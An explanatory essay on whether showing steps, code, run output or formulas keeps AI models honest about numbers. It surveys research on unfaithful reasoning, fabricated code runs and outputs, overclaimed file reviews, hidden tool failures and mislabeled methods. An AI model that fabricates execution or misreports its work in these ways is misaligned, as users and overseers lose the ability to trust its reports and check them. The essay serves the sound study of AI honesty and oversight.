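# Showing work as an honesty mechanism when AI models present calculations

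## What showing work is expected to do

People now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for many kinds of numbers, such as a loan balance, the average of a column or next year's revenue under a different growth rate. If the model gives only the number, readers have little way to tell whether it did a careful calculation or produced a figure that merely looks right, because the sentence can be equally fluent either way. Users therefore often ask a model to show its work, which means displaying written steps, program code, a program's output or a spreadsheet formula that accounts for the number.

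Vendors encourage users to ask AI models to show their work. OpenAI's *Analyzing data with ChatGPT* (2026) advises users who care about the numbers to ask how the model got them, including its assumptions and formulas, and to verify a couple of key figures before sharing them. The hope is that someone will catch a made-up number if the work is shown, and that a model will make up fewer numbers if it has to show how it got them.

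Showing work began as a way to improve models' arithmetic. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) observed that the models of the day could write simple programs but struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. They suspected this was partly because the models had to produce the answer in one pass, so they gave them a "scratchpad", a stretch of text for intermediate results. To add 29 and 57, the model wrote out each column with its carry before giving the sum. With the scratchpad, the share of polynomials evaluated correctly rose from 8.8% to 20.1% for a model shown only a few worked examples, and from 31.8% to 50.7% for a smaller model given further training. But when trained on few examples of real Python programs, a model that wrote out every step predicted the programs' results less accurately than one that answered directly (5% against 10%). The last advantage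 the researchers listed was that inspecting the steps could help find common errors and improve the format.

Two papers from 2022 also aimed to improve accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* got models to write out steps by putting examples in the prompt. It described the result as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but cautioned that fully characterizing the computation behind an answer remained an open question. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues had the model write its steps as a program, which a Python interpreter then ran to get the answer. This method beat a much larger model by 15 percentage points on a set of school word problems. A gain in accuracy does not show whether the steps keep a model honest.

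### Errors and falsifications

Suppose someone asks a model what $10,000 becomes after 7 years at 5% interest, compounded annually. The answer is 10,000 × 1.05^7, or $14,071.00. The model swaps two digits and reports $14,701, which is $630 too high.

A wrong number can be an honest error, if the model worked through the calculation and slipped on the last figure, or a falsification, if the model did no calculation and presented a plausible figure as a calculated one. A reader can't tell which from the number alone. A model can also falsify its account of the method by writing that it ran the calculation in Python when no code ran. It can do this even when the number is correct. For example, a model that guesses the right balance, $14,071, and claims to have run Python gives the reader a false reason to trust the answer.

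Research integrity offices have long dealt with similar distinctions. The US rule for federally funded health research (Federal Register, 2024) defines fabrication as making up data or results and reporting them, and falsification as manipulating materials or changing or omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research. For a model's numbers, the term "falsification" can cover both. The rule excludes honest error, and a finding of misconduct also involves deciding whether the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

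To judge whether an error was honest, the US Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) recommends checking the claimed mistake against the research record, looking for a pattern, and asking whether the error is scientifically plausible. When there are many allegations, a committee might check whether most of the errors pushed the data towards the hypothesis. The same reasoning applies fairly well to a model's calculations. One swapped pair of digits is a plausible slip, but twenty projected balances, all wrong in the direction the user was hoping for, would be hard to attribute to chance.

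State of mind is much harder to apply to AI models. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that departs from the model's own belief, made with the intent that the listener accept it, and inaccuracy as a false belief. It estimates belief by asking the model about the same fact several times without pressure and checking for a consistent answer. This works for a fact the model can restate, such as a poverty rate, but is less help in deciding whether the model actually did a particular sum.

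Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, describe a hypothetical agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, which reports that all tests passed although its log shows a failed test. If the agent acknowledges the failure in its reasoning trace, the text a model generates before its answer, just before it makes the report, they count that as evidence of dishonesty. Without such evidence the report is still false, but their verdict on honesty is "inconclusive". They also refuse to treat a summary of the trace as direct evidence, and users often see only a summary. Most users who receive the $14,701 figure therefore cannot tell whether the model was dishonest.

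It makes sense, then, to define falsification by comparing the claim with what happened, and to leave intent aside unless there is evidence of it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of model deception, likewise lists fabricated facts separately from deliberate lies told in pursuit of a goal. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) use a definition that doesn't depend on intent in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared each final report with the record of what the model had opened. In 67.9% of runs the model missed at least one file, even though a file counted as reviewed if the model had seen a single distinctive line. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, with 52.8% explicitly claiming full coverage and the rest not mentioning the gap. Although this task involved reviewing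 files rather than calculating, a false claim to have read a file is the same sort of fault as a false claim to have run code.

A falsified number need not be invented, either. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The $14,701 would be an example if it were the true balance of another account in the same workbook. When no file contained a number, Alfaqeeh and colleagues recorded it as "not found" rather than fabricated, because an agent may compute a value and fail to save it.

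### Four kinds of shown work

The wrong balance looks different in each form of shown work, and so does the job of finding it.

To show its steps, the model might write a single line, 10,000 × 1.05^7 = 14,701. A reader can see that the formula is right but has to work out the power to find the error. A year-by-year version is easier to check: 10,500.00, 11,025.00, 11,576.25, 12,155.06, 12,762.82, 13,400.96, 14,701.00. The last step adds about $1,300, but 5% of $13,401 is about $670, and most people can see that without a calculator. However, writing out the steps doesn't guarantee that each line follows from the one before. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes this point about scratchpads, which store intermediate values without validating the move from one to the next. The steps also may not be how the model got its answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso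 (2026) found in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* that models often settle on an answer before writing any steps. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) rates displayed reasoning as better suited to flagging unreliable answers than to certifying correct ones.

The model could instead display code as text:

`print(round(10000 * 1.05**7, 2))`

The sentence below the code is "This gives $14,701." The code is correct, so reading it won't reveal the error. A reader who runs it gets 14071.0 and immediately knows the sentence is wrong, but one who only looks it over may well trust the number more because the code is correct. The reader also can't tell from the text whether the model ran the code or just wrote down a result.

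Some products do run the code they show. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* explains that for some tasks ChatGPT writes Python and executes it in a notebook, and it tells users to review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on the result. If the line above really runs, the output is 14071.0. The reply can still give the wrong balance if the model miscopies that output, which a reader can catch by comparing the two. If 14701 was typed directly into the code, the output and the reply will agree, so the reader has to look inside the code. The model may also have written the "output" itself without running anything. Nye and colleagues trained models to write out the successive states of a running program without running it, so a model can generate plain text that looks like a program's output. To rule that out, the reader needs a record of the run that comes from the software and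 not from the model.

In a spreadsheet, the deposit, rate and number of years might sit in cells B1, B2 and B3, with this formula below them:

`=B1*(1+B2)^B3`

With those inputs, the cell should show 14,071.00. If it shows 14,701, it does not contain the formula above, and quite possibly the model typed the number in. Microsoft's *Show and print formulas* explains that Excel displays results in cells and formulas in the formula bar, and that pressing Ctrl and the grave accent shows every formula on the sheet. A reader can also change the rate to 6%, which changes the result to 15,036.30 if the cell contains the formula but has no effect if the number was typed in. Anthropic builds on this in Claude for Excel, an add-in that cites clickable cells in its answers and leaves formulas intact when it edits, so that dependent cells recompute. Anthropic nevertheless advises against using it for audit-critical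 calculations without verification.

All of these checks assume that the formula is the right one. Suppose the model uses simple interest, which pays 5% of the original deposit each year and no interest on interest:

`=B1*(1+B2*B3)`

The cell now shows $13,500, which is $571 too low. Recalculating the sheet gives $13,500 every time because the arithmetic is correct, and the cell still updates when the interest rate changes. Reading the formula exposes the mistake. Anyone who knows that compound growth needs an exponent can see that the formula multiplies the rate by the number of years instead of using the years as a power, and can reject the answer without doing any arithmetic. The same mistake in a written step or a line of code can be caught the same way. The error in the $14,701 beside a correct line of code can't be found by reading the code, but recomputing the answer reveals it immediately.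 A reader who only checks the method or only recomputes the answer will therefore miss one of these two kinds of mistake.

### Revealing and deterring

Shown work might reveal falsification, making it detectable afterward, or deter it, making it less likely to happen. It might do one without the other. A live spreadsheet could expose a typed-in $14,701 to anyone who clicks the cell, while the model goes on typing such numbers as often as before. Conversely, a model might falsify less when its instructions announce an audit that nobody carries out.

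Revealing takes several things in a row, and a simple product describes it:

chance of revealing a falsification = a × c × d

Here a is the chance that the shown work contains a trace of the falsification, c is the chance that someone checks that item, and d is the chance that the check finds the trace. Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so d is the success rate of checks made on work that contains a trace. With a at 0.8, c at 0.2 and d at 0.7, the product is 0.112, so checks would catch about one falsification in nine.

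Those three values are invented. Estimating a would require comparing shown work with the computation that really took place, estimating c would require evidence about users' habits, and estimating d would require tests of readers and checking programs. The arithmetic still helps show where improvement would matter most. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so with c at 0.2, even perfectly transparent work and an infallible checker would reveal only one falsification in five. Raising a from 0.8 to 1 lifts the result to 0.14, while raising c to 1 lifts it to 0.56.

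The factors also depend on the form of the work and the kind of falsification. The year-by-year list plainly shows the trace of the wrong balance, so d should be high for anyone who looks. When the code is correct but the number beside it is wrong, d is close to zero for someone who only reads the code and close to one for someone who runs it. If the model falsely claims that it compared its figure with the bank's own statement, the displayed formula contains no trace of the lie, so a is roughly zero however diligent the reader is.

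Repetition raises the chance of detection by less when a few users do most of the checking. If a model falsifies ten numbers and a user has an independent 0.112 chance of catching each one, the chance of catching at least one is about 70%. But checking is unlikely to be independent across numbers. If one user in five checks everything and the other four check nothing, the average c is still 0.2, but the chance that a given user catches any of the ten falls to about 20%.

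The prospect of discovery can deter a person if the likely penalty outweighs the gain. Deterrence is less direct for a model, because a user who catches the $14,701 does not change the parameters that will produce the next user's answer. The prospect of a check can affect a model's answers only if training has made the model sensitive to that prospect, or if something in the prompt, such as a request for live formulas, changes what it writes.

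A fall in wrong numbers would be weak evidence that this had happened. Writing out steps and using code raise accuracy, so a model that has to supply a formula may stop reporting $14,701 because the spreadsheet now does the arithmetic, and some of the errors that disappear will have been honest mistakes. A cleaner test would keep the task and tools the same and vary only whether the model has reason to expect a check. Comparisons between fields of work don't isolate that effect. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, tempted nine models to misreport across ten categories of professional work and found the lowest rate of deception, 37.2%, in software engineering. They suggest this may reflect the presence of executable tests, but software also differs from medicine and law in many other ways.

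## Whether written steps are the ones that produced the number

Language models train on many explanations of arithmetic, most of them by people who learned to add in columns at school. A model can learn from that text to write similar explanations. It also learns to get sums right, but nothing in training forces its explanations to match how it calculates, so it can present a correct method that it did not use.

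Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a clear case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, by building a simplified stand-in for it out of units called features. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 9". For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features activated which others on the way to the answer. They then suppressed or swapped some of those features in the real model to see whether its output changed as they expected from the trace.

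### Adding 36 and 59

When the model answered 36 + 59, the trace showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum's rough size. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" activated a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other calculated only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated an entry in what amounts to a memorized addition table, which gave "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

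The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the sum again inside this longer conversation, they found the same features as before, so the follow-up question had not prompted the model to switch to the school method.

The researchers had some evidence that the table entry affects the model's output. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where getting the right year, 1995, also requires adding 36 to 59. When they replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" one, the predicted year changed to 1998.

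The model's account of carrying the 1 is therefore a false description of how it got the answer, though the answer is right and there is no evidence of intent to deceive. A careful reader couldn't detect this from the explanation, because every line of it is correct arithmetic.

The explanation is also post-hoc, because the model wrote it after giving its one-word answer. Steps written before the answer are more likely to be faithful. Each number the model writes becomes part of the text it works from next, so the steps can at least influence the result.

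### Working backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues also found unfaithful steps written before the answer. They gave the model a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, although the model has no direct way to compute that cosine. In one version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and arrived at 4.

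The trace showed that the model worked backward from the user's suggested answer. It divided the 4 in the user's message by the 5 it was about to multiply by, and wrote the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the working changed too and consistently ended at the new suggestion. The actual cosine is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), which makes the product about 3.78.

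Without a hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the trace and concluded that the model was probably guessing, though they could not rule out a computation that their method missed. But when the problem required the square root of 0.64, the trace showed that the model did compute the square root of 64, and a wrong hint did not change the result. The same model produced faithful and unfaithful steps on fairly similar problems, and a user would have struggled to tell them apart by style.

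These findings come from one small model that is now two years old. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes, which they describe as existence proofs. The cases show that a model can display a method it did not use, but we can't infer from them how often models do so.

Later work has mostly studied models' behavior instead of their internals, which allows for many more models and questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) briefly reviews evidence that models frequently base an answer on a hint without mentioning it, and that they sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, which fits what Cox and colleagues found. It also cites evidence that steps tend to be faithful when the model needs them to get the answer.

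### Altering a step

A common way to test whether an answer depends on the written steps is to change one of them. For example, a model might list the yearly balances for $10,000 growing at 5% over seven years, with $11,576.25 after year three. A researcher changes that balance to $11,756.25, deletes everything after it and has the model continue. If the model ends at about $14,290, it used the altered balance. If it points out the mistake and ends at $14,071, it read the altered balance and rejected it. If it ends at $14,071 without comment, the written balance did not determine the answer.

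Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran this test on small open models, using only questions that the model had first answered correctly. On school word problems, Google's Gemma-2-9B silently ignored 94.5% of the altered steps and followed 3.9% to a wrong answer. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it followed 40.9%. When they made the same kind of change, to a number or an operator, in harder multistep arithmetic, it followed 64.5%. Another AI model sorted the responses, and the wording of its instructions heavily affected the split between ignored and openly corrected steps but had little effect on the share followed to a wrong answer.

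The written steps seem to matter more as a problem gets harder for the model. Jia and Mu see trouble for monitoring on both easy problems, where the text carries little information, and hard ones, where errors spread. But when an error spreads, someone checking the number can find the wrong line above the wrong answer. On easy problems, the reader may find a wrong line above a correct answer and reject both.

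*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) applied a stricter version of the test to twelve open reasoning models, which write a long trace before answering. Each of its 7,186 items, which cover seven kinds of task, pairs a question with a passage of plausible but flawed reasoning that leads to a particular wrong answer. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the passages, and a second model screened them. The researchers put the passage at the start of the model's own trace, as if the model had written it, and compared what followed with an ordinary run. They kept only the cases where the passage argued against the model's original position.

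They scored each pair of runs with a simple rule:

faithful = χ(o) × χ(o′) × κ(o, o′)

Here o is the ordinary output and o′ is the output after the flawed passage. For each output, χ is 1 if the reasoning and answer agree throughout, or if the model explains any change of position by identifying what was wrong, and 0 otherwise. κ is 1 if the flawed passage changed the position taken in the model's later reasoning or in its answer. A model counts as faithful only if χ is 1 for both outputs and κ is 1.

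By this measure, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. The lowest scores were in the areas that matter most for calculations. In mathematics 28% of outputs were faithful and in code 24%, compared with 70% for legal questions. The best model in mathematics, Qwen3-32B, reached only 48%. The most common failure was an inconsistency after the flawed passage. Sometimes the reasoning pointed to one answer and the model gave another, correcting itself without explanation. Han and colleagues suggest that this happens more in mathematics because a model has to repair a local error before it can finish, whereas a legal question often has several defensible answers.

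The models were reacting to an error that someone else had planted, and quietly recovering from it is often good for accuracy, so the 72% figure does not mean that 72% of mathematical explanations are false. The rule is also harsh on a model that names the flaw and returns to its original answer. Because the answer has not changed, κ is 0 and the output counts as unfaithful, although most readers would call that response exemplary.

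Han and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The share of faithful outputs fell from 60% to 46% for one 7-billion-parameter model and from 61% to 51% for another. In current practice, reinforcement learning mostly rewards correct final answers and proper formatting. If it gives little weight to whether the steps lead to the answer, the drop is not surprising.

Altering the steps also can't show where their values came from. In the cosine case, changing the written 0.8 to 0.7 might well have lowered the answer to 3.5. That would show that the answer depended, in a sense, on the written steps, but the 0.8 itself came from the user's hint. Jia and Mu accordingly limit their claims to whether the text influences the answer, and leave open whether it describes the model's internal computation. Tracing the source of the 0.8 requires changing the question. *Position*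 (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test of this type, which changes the factors that the model cited as decisive and checks whether its behavior changes accordingly. For instance, if a model says it preferred one loan because of its lower fee, raising that fee should affect the choice.

### Following a given procedure

Another approach is to tell the model exactly which method to use. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models two numbers and a list of instructions, such as "S3 = S1 + S2" and "S4 = S3 - S2", and asked for the final value. The 55,000 problems had from 5 to 95 steps each, and a program worked out the right answers. A written step counted as correct if it followed from the model's own earlier values to within 0.1%, so one early mistake did not make every later step wrong.

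Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step lists to 20% on 95-step lists. Among the ten models that usually showed their steps, the share of the list completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%. Bad arithmetic was the most common first error, but on longer lists the models increasingly used the wrong earlier value or skipped a step. On the longest lists, 43% of the wrong answers were cases where the program could find no answer in the required format.

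For seven of the ten models, 12–20% of all problems ended in a right answer despite at least one wrong step. These cases made up 29–41% of those models' right answers. When every step was correct, the final answer was still wrong or missing 11–27% of the time. In one example, with inputs 8 and 7, Mistral-7B gave the answer 12, wrote out steps that correctly led to 8, and then gave 12 again, so those steps did not produce its answer.

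Some of the mismatches have innocent explanations. The lists could include values not used in the final answer, and an error in one of those would not affect the answer. Panda and colleagues also recorded the first value a model wrote for each step, so an error it later corrected still counted.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest overall accuracy, at 60%, but wrote intermediate values in only 15.5% of its outputs. The prompt asked for these values but also told the model to output only the answer. Newer models can do much more without written steps. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

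If steps tend to be faithful when the model needs them, this matters for ordinary users because the model may not need them for simple calculations. It can probably calculate seven years of interest without writing anything, so it may show steps for that calculation only because someone asked for them.

### Right answers with invalid steps

Steps can also be invalid, which is a separate problem from being unfaithful. The account of carrying the 1 was valid but unfaithful. If a model tried three cases, noticed a pattern, assumed that it always held and wrote all of this down, its account would be faithful but the argument would be invalid.

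In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often right answers rest on bad arguments. They collected solutions by two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems that each had a definite answer. Mathematics graduate students then judged whether every step followed from the problem and the steps before it. The models got 117 answers (80.1%) right, but only 39.7% of all solutions were sound. About half of the right answers (49.6%) had sound reasoning behind them. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 answers right, but none of those solutions was sound.

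Across the flawed solutions in their full dataset, which also includes proofs, 59.8% of the errors were logical fallacies and 34.1% were guesses, such as generalizing from a few examples. Calculation mistakes were only part of the remaining 6% or so, so rechecking only the arithmetic would have missed nearly all of these flaws.

These rates probably overstate the problem for everyday numbers. Competition mathematics demands a proof that no other answer is possible, while a loan balance needs only the right formula and correct arithmetic. The models are also from early 2025. Still, the results show that a right answer is poor evidence for the argument written above it. The model may have reached the answer by luck. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), discussing right answers that followed faulty steps, also raises the possibility that the model used some computation it never wrote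 down.

A competent reader with enough time can find an invalid step in an argument from the page alone, but researchers needed access to the model's internals to find out that Claude 3.5 Haiku never carried the 1.

### Summaries in place of traces

When a product shows only a summary of the reasoning trace, the summary may not reflect the trace, which itself may not reflect what the model did.

Suppose the trace behind the $14,701 balance ends with "13,401 plus 5%, call it 14,701". The summary might read "Calculated seven years of compound growth", which describes most of the trace fairly but omits the one phrase that would have warned the reader. A summary can also make a messy process look tidy by leaving out abandoned attempts or a point where the model adopted the user's own figure. It therefore makes sense that Xiao and colleagues refuse to treat a summary as direct evidence.

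Researchers also have less access to closed commercial models. Han and colleagues left them out of their main results partly because the companies' systems often block edits to the reasoning trace, for example by checking a digital signature. When the researchers put the flawed reasoning in the conversation instead, the models often treated it as written by the user. Experiments that alter the steps therefore provide the least evidence about the commercial models that most people use.

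### When valid steps are enough

A good reply to all this is that a valid derivation supports its conclusion no matter who or what wrote it, or why. If 6 + 9 is 15, and 3 + 5 plus the carried 1 is 9, then 36 + 59 is 95, even if the model got there by another route. Mathematicians likewise accept proofs without knowing how the author first came to believe the theorem.

I think this reply is right about a large class of calculations, if the reader can check every step from inputs they already have. The interest calculation qualifies because the user supplied the deposit, the rate and the number of years, the formula is standard, and each yearly balance follows from the one before. The reader must also confirm that the formula suits the question and that the steps end at the number reported, which would have exposed Mistral's 12. If the calculation passes these checks, an unfaithful derivation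 supports the number as well as a faithful one.

The reply applies even to part of the cosine case. The model reached 0.8 by working backwards, but anyone with a calculator can find that the cosine is about 0.755 and reject the answer without knowing anything about hints.

Showing work is less effective as an honesty mechanism when a step contains a judgment. Suppose a company has revenue of $2 million and its owner tells the model that next year's figure should be around $2.3 million. The model writes that 15% growth is a reasonable assumption and multiplies correctly. Next year's actual growth rate isn't known yet, so a reader can't check the assumption against it. But if the model picked 15% because it leads to $2.3 million, the forecast only repeats the owner's hope, and the written steps can't show that. They show only what revenue would be if growth were 15%.

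A valid derivation is also weak evidence about the next answer. Someone who checks one sum and sees a sound method may reasonably expect the model to use the same method on the next hundred. If the model actually combines a rough estimate with a memorized last digit, it may fail on sums that column addition would get right, and the explanation doesn't show which ones.

The reply fails for claims about events, such as "I used a calculator" or "I ran the code". Checking the mathematics cannot confirm that the model used a calculator, even if the cosine is right. If a model writes that it looked up today's exchange rate, found 1.08 dollars to the euro and converted €5,000 to $5,400, the reader can quickly verify that the multiplication is correct. That doesn't show whether the rate was 1.08 or whether the model looked anything up. Similarly, checking an average of forty temperature readings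 doesn't show whether the readings were real. To settle these questions, the reader needs the published rate, the instrument's data or a log that the model did not write.

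## Reported code runs and real ones

A number below a program may be the model's own statement, output that the model wrote, or output from an interpreter, the software that runs Python code. As the compound-interest example showed, readers often can't tell these apart.

In products that can run code, the model writes the program in a format that the surrounding software recognizes. The software pauses the model, sends the program to an interpreter, and pastes the result into the conversation before the model continues. Without this setup, the model keeps writing whatever is likely to follow a program, which in its training text is often the program's output.

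A program determines the reported output only when it is run. If a model writes the output itself, the code only influences its guess, so the model could write 14701.0 where an interpreter would have to return 14071.0. Claiming to have run code that never ran, or presenting made-up output as the result of a run, is fabricated execution.

### Chats with no interpreter

Someone reading a saved chat usually can't tell whether the code in it ran. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by studying chats in which the model could not run code. The chats come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, held through a free website in 2023 and 2024. The website, whose source code is public, sent the models only the conversation and a few settings, with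 no tools, so any claim by a model to have run a program was false.

O'Brien and colleagues used AI models to search 11,429 English conversations containing Python for signs that the user expected something the chatbot couldn't do, then checked the candidates by hand. In 84 conversations, the user asked the chatbot to run a program or give its literal output. A simple text search found replies acknowledging some limitation in 35.7% of these, compared with 62.9% of conversations in which users asked for pictures or other non-text output. The researchers suggest that this may be because a chatbot limited to text can easily fabricate a program's output, which is text, but can't fabricate an image.

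They did not count how often the models invented output, but they describe several cases. One user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them add up to 389. The model wrote a program to try the combinations, then a block labeled "Output" with two answers: 30, 105, 248 and 6, and 248, 101, 26 and 14. Both sets do add up to 389, so a reader who checked only the addition would have found nothing wrong. But neither 6 nor 14 was in the user's list, and a program that picks numbers from the list can't return them.

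Other inventions are harder to catch. One user pasted in a table, asked for correlations, and got a program that called a statistics library, followed by a list of coefficients and significance levels. Hardly anyone can check such figures by eye. In a chess-like game, the model reported that a random function had returned 3. Any number from 1 to 8 would have been equally plausible, so the result itself could not be checked. After this user questioned the model about how it had made the call, it eventually described its numbers as "purely hypothetical examples".

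One user ran a model's script to count the parameters of a neural network and got 6,565,536, but the model had reported 7,155,072. In other chats, users didn't comment on the invented results, although they may have checked them elsewhere. Users could also overlook plainly impossible numbers. One user moved on to the next problem after a model worked out by hand that the Earth's effective temperature is about 0.6 kelvin, or roughly −272°C, when the usual answer is about 255 kelvin.

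The models in WildChat are long out of date, but a much stronger one did the same thing. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported testing a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model had no code tool, yet in 71 transcripts it claimed to have run code on its own laptop. As O'Brien and colleagues note, Transluce found that o3 often made up actions it claimed to have taken for users and defended these claims at length when challenged. Asking a model whether it ran the code is therefore a poor check.

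The count of 71 transcripts doesn't measure how often ordinary users would have met such claims. The released o3 also had a Python tool, according to OpenAI's system card, and a model that can run code has fewer occasions to invent a run. But invented runs are also harder to spot when real ones are common, because "I ran this in Python" is often true, unlike a language model's claim to own a laptop, which is obviously false.

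Broken tools and missing files are also routine in real work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that, when a file or web address was unavailable, simulated the outcome and answered confidently without mentioning the failure. If someone asks an agent to average a column in a spreadsheet that failed to upload, the agent might report an average anyway, and the person would be more likely to believe it because the agent can usually open spreadsheets.

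### Grading the program instead of the prose

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which a model can't earn credit by falsely claiming to have run code. The benchmark, AtmosCoder-Bench, contains 436 calculation problems from 13 textbooks. In one problem, a city 7 km wide and 13 km long lies under a well-mixed layer of air 1.5 km deep. The model must calculate the sulfur dioxide concentration over the city from the wind speed, the city's emissions and the amount already in the incoming air.

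The model must answer with a Python function called `solve()` that takes each of these quantities as an input. The benchmark's software runs the function and compares the returned value with the reference answer, here 19.75 micrograms per cubic meter, accepting anything within 5%. If the model writes outside the function that the answer is 30, the grade does not change. The instructions also forbid typing a precomputed answer into the function, because a program that runs can still contain an invented result.

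Part of the motivation came from AtmosSci-Bench, an earlier multiple-choice benchmark whose records Ran and colleagues re-examined. On a question about how fast water soaks into soil, the model described running its code and gave 3.87 as the rate after two hours. The code contained a reversed formula and would have returned about 4.63, but the benchmark scored the answer as correct because 3.87 matched the correct option. A grader who sees only the final choice can't detect this kind of fabrication.

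Ran and colleagues then checked their own results for fabricated execution. They used roughly 21,000 answers from the eight model configurations that had answered every problem both with code and in prose, three times each. They searched these for statements that a machine had run a computation and returned a result, which flagged 26 answers. Two AI annotators narrowed these to ten, and two experts confirmed that all ten were fabricated. Eight came from the two versions of ClimateGPT, a model adapted to climate topics, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B, a small general-purpose model.

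In one of these, the larger ClimateGPT wrote its function and then added a session in which it appeared to load a grading program, submit the function and get back 1,500,000. The grading program did not exist. When the benchmark ran the function, it returned the correct answer, 0.000005. If the benchmark had graded the text instead of running the code, the invented number would have counted as the model's answer.

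In another answer, the same model displayed two runs that both returned 0.05, as if one confirmed the other. The second run included the expression it had supposedly evaluated, the square root of 0.0333 × 9.81 × 50 / 300, so anyone with a calculator could have found that the correct value is about 0.233.

Qwen's made-up output was far more convincing. It listed nine results and wrote that the code produces them. When the researchers ran the code, its results began to differ from the listed ones at the seventh digit. The same program with the same inputs should give the same digits every time, so the listed values must have been predictions. Nobody would have noticed the discrepancy by reading the answer. If the model had guessed every digit correctly, running the code again would not have exposed the false claim either, and the researchers would have needed a log of what had run.

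None of the ten fabrications came from a frontier model, which is somewhat reassuring. But the search covered only the models' answers, not their reasoning traces, and it relied on wording, so it would have missed a fabrication phrased in an unexpected way. It also covered only models that had answered in both formats, which included GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash but left out several other strong models in the benchmark, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. ClimateGPT, which produced most of the fabrications, solved at most about 3% of the problems with code, so it is a poor guide to the models most people use.

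Requiring code made little difference to how many problems the capable models got right. GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned on scored 97.6% with code and 95.6% in prose. DeepSeek-V4-flash without reasoning did slightly better in prose, at 83.1% against 81.7%. The difference was about 3 points or less in all six configurations of general-purpose models. For these models, the main benefit of running code was that someone could audit the calculation.

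Some individual problems had larger differences, often because a prose answer gave the right formula and then a result that didn't match it. One problem was to calculate the flow of moisture near a cloud droplet. The governing law has a minus sign because vapor moves toward drier air. In prose, models wrote the law with its minus sign, then wrote that they would calculate the magnitude, and dropped the sign. Only 6 of 18 prose answers kept it, compared with 14 of 18 answers in code.

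When a program runs, its output has to come from the formula written in the code, whereas the number in a prose derivation may not come from the formula shown. Qwen-3.6-27B dropped the minus sign in its code too, but a reader could identify the line of code where it happened.

### Real runs with false descriptions

An interpreter guarantees that a number came from a program, but it does not check the model's description of that program, so a model can run one method and report a different one.

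Ran and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a problem about a smell. A factory releases a gas from a 10-meter stack on an overcast night, and the question is how far downwind people can still detect it. The answer depends on how quickly the plume spreads, which engineers estimate with published sets of coefficients. The problem explicitly asks for the Turner coefficients. GPT-5.5 wrote that it had used Turner, but it used a different set, by Briggs. For the sideways spread of the plume in meters, the two formulas are:

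Turner: 68 × d^0.894, with the distance d in kilometers

Briggs: 0.08 × x / √(1 + 0.0001 × x), with the distance x in meters

At 500 meters, Turner's formula gives a spread of 36.6 meters and Briggs's gives 39.0, so neither result looks wrong. The full calculation gives a limit of detection of about 0.54 km with the Turner coefficients and about 0.47 km with the Briggs ones. Ran and colleagues examined 23 answers that used the Briggs formulas, and 21 of them explicitly attributed the coefficients to Turner. A reader would have to know both formulas or look them up to notice the error.

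The paper's main text says the model executed the Briggs formulas, but its supplement lists the examined answers under the prose format, in which no code ran. Running code would not have corrected the false label "Turner", because a program containing the Briggs formulas would return 0.47 km every time, whatever the label.

Ran and colleagues write that the misreport served to make the answer appear compliant, which suggests a motive, but their evidence shows only that the label was wrong. Both sets of coefficients are organized by the same weather classes, and a model could easily have learned to associate the better-known name with the wrong equations, so the falsification may have been innocent.

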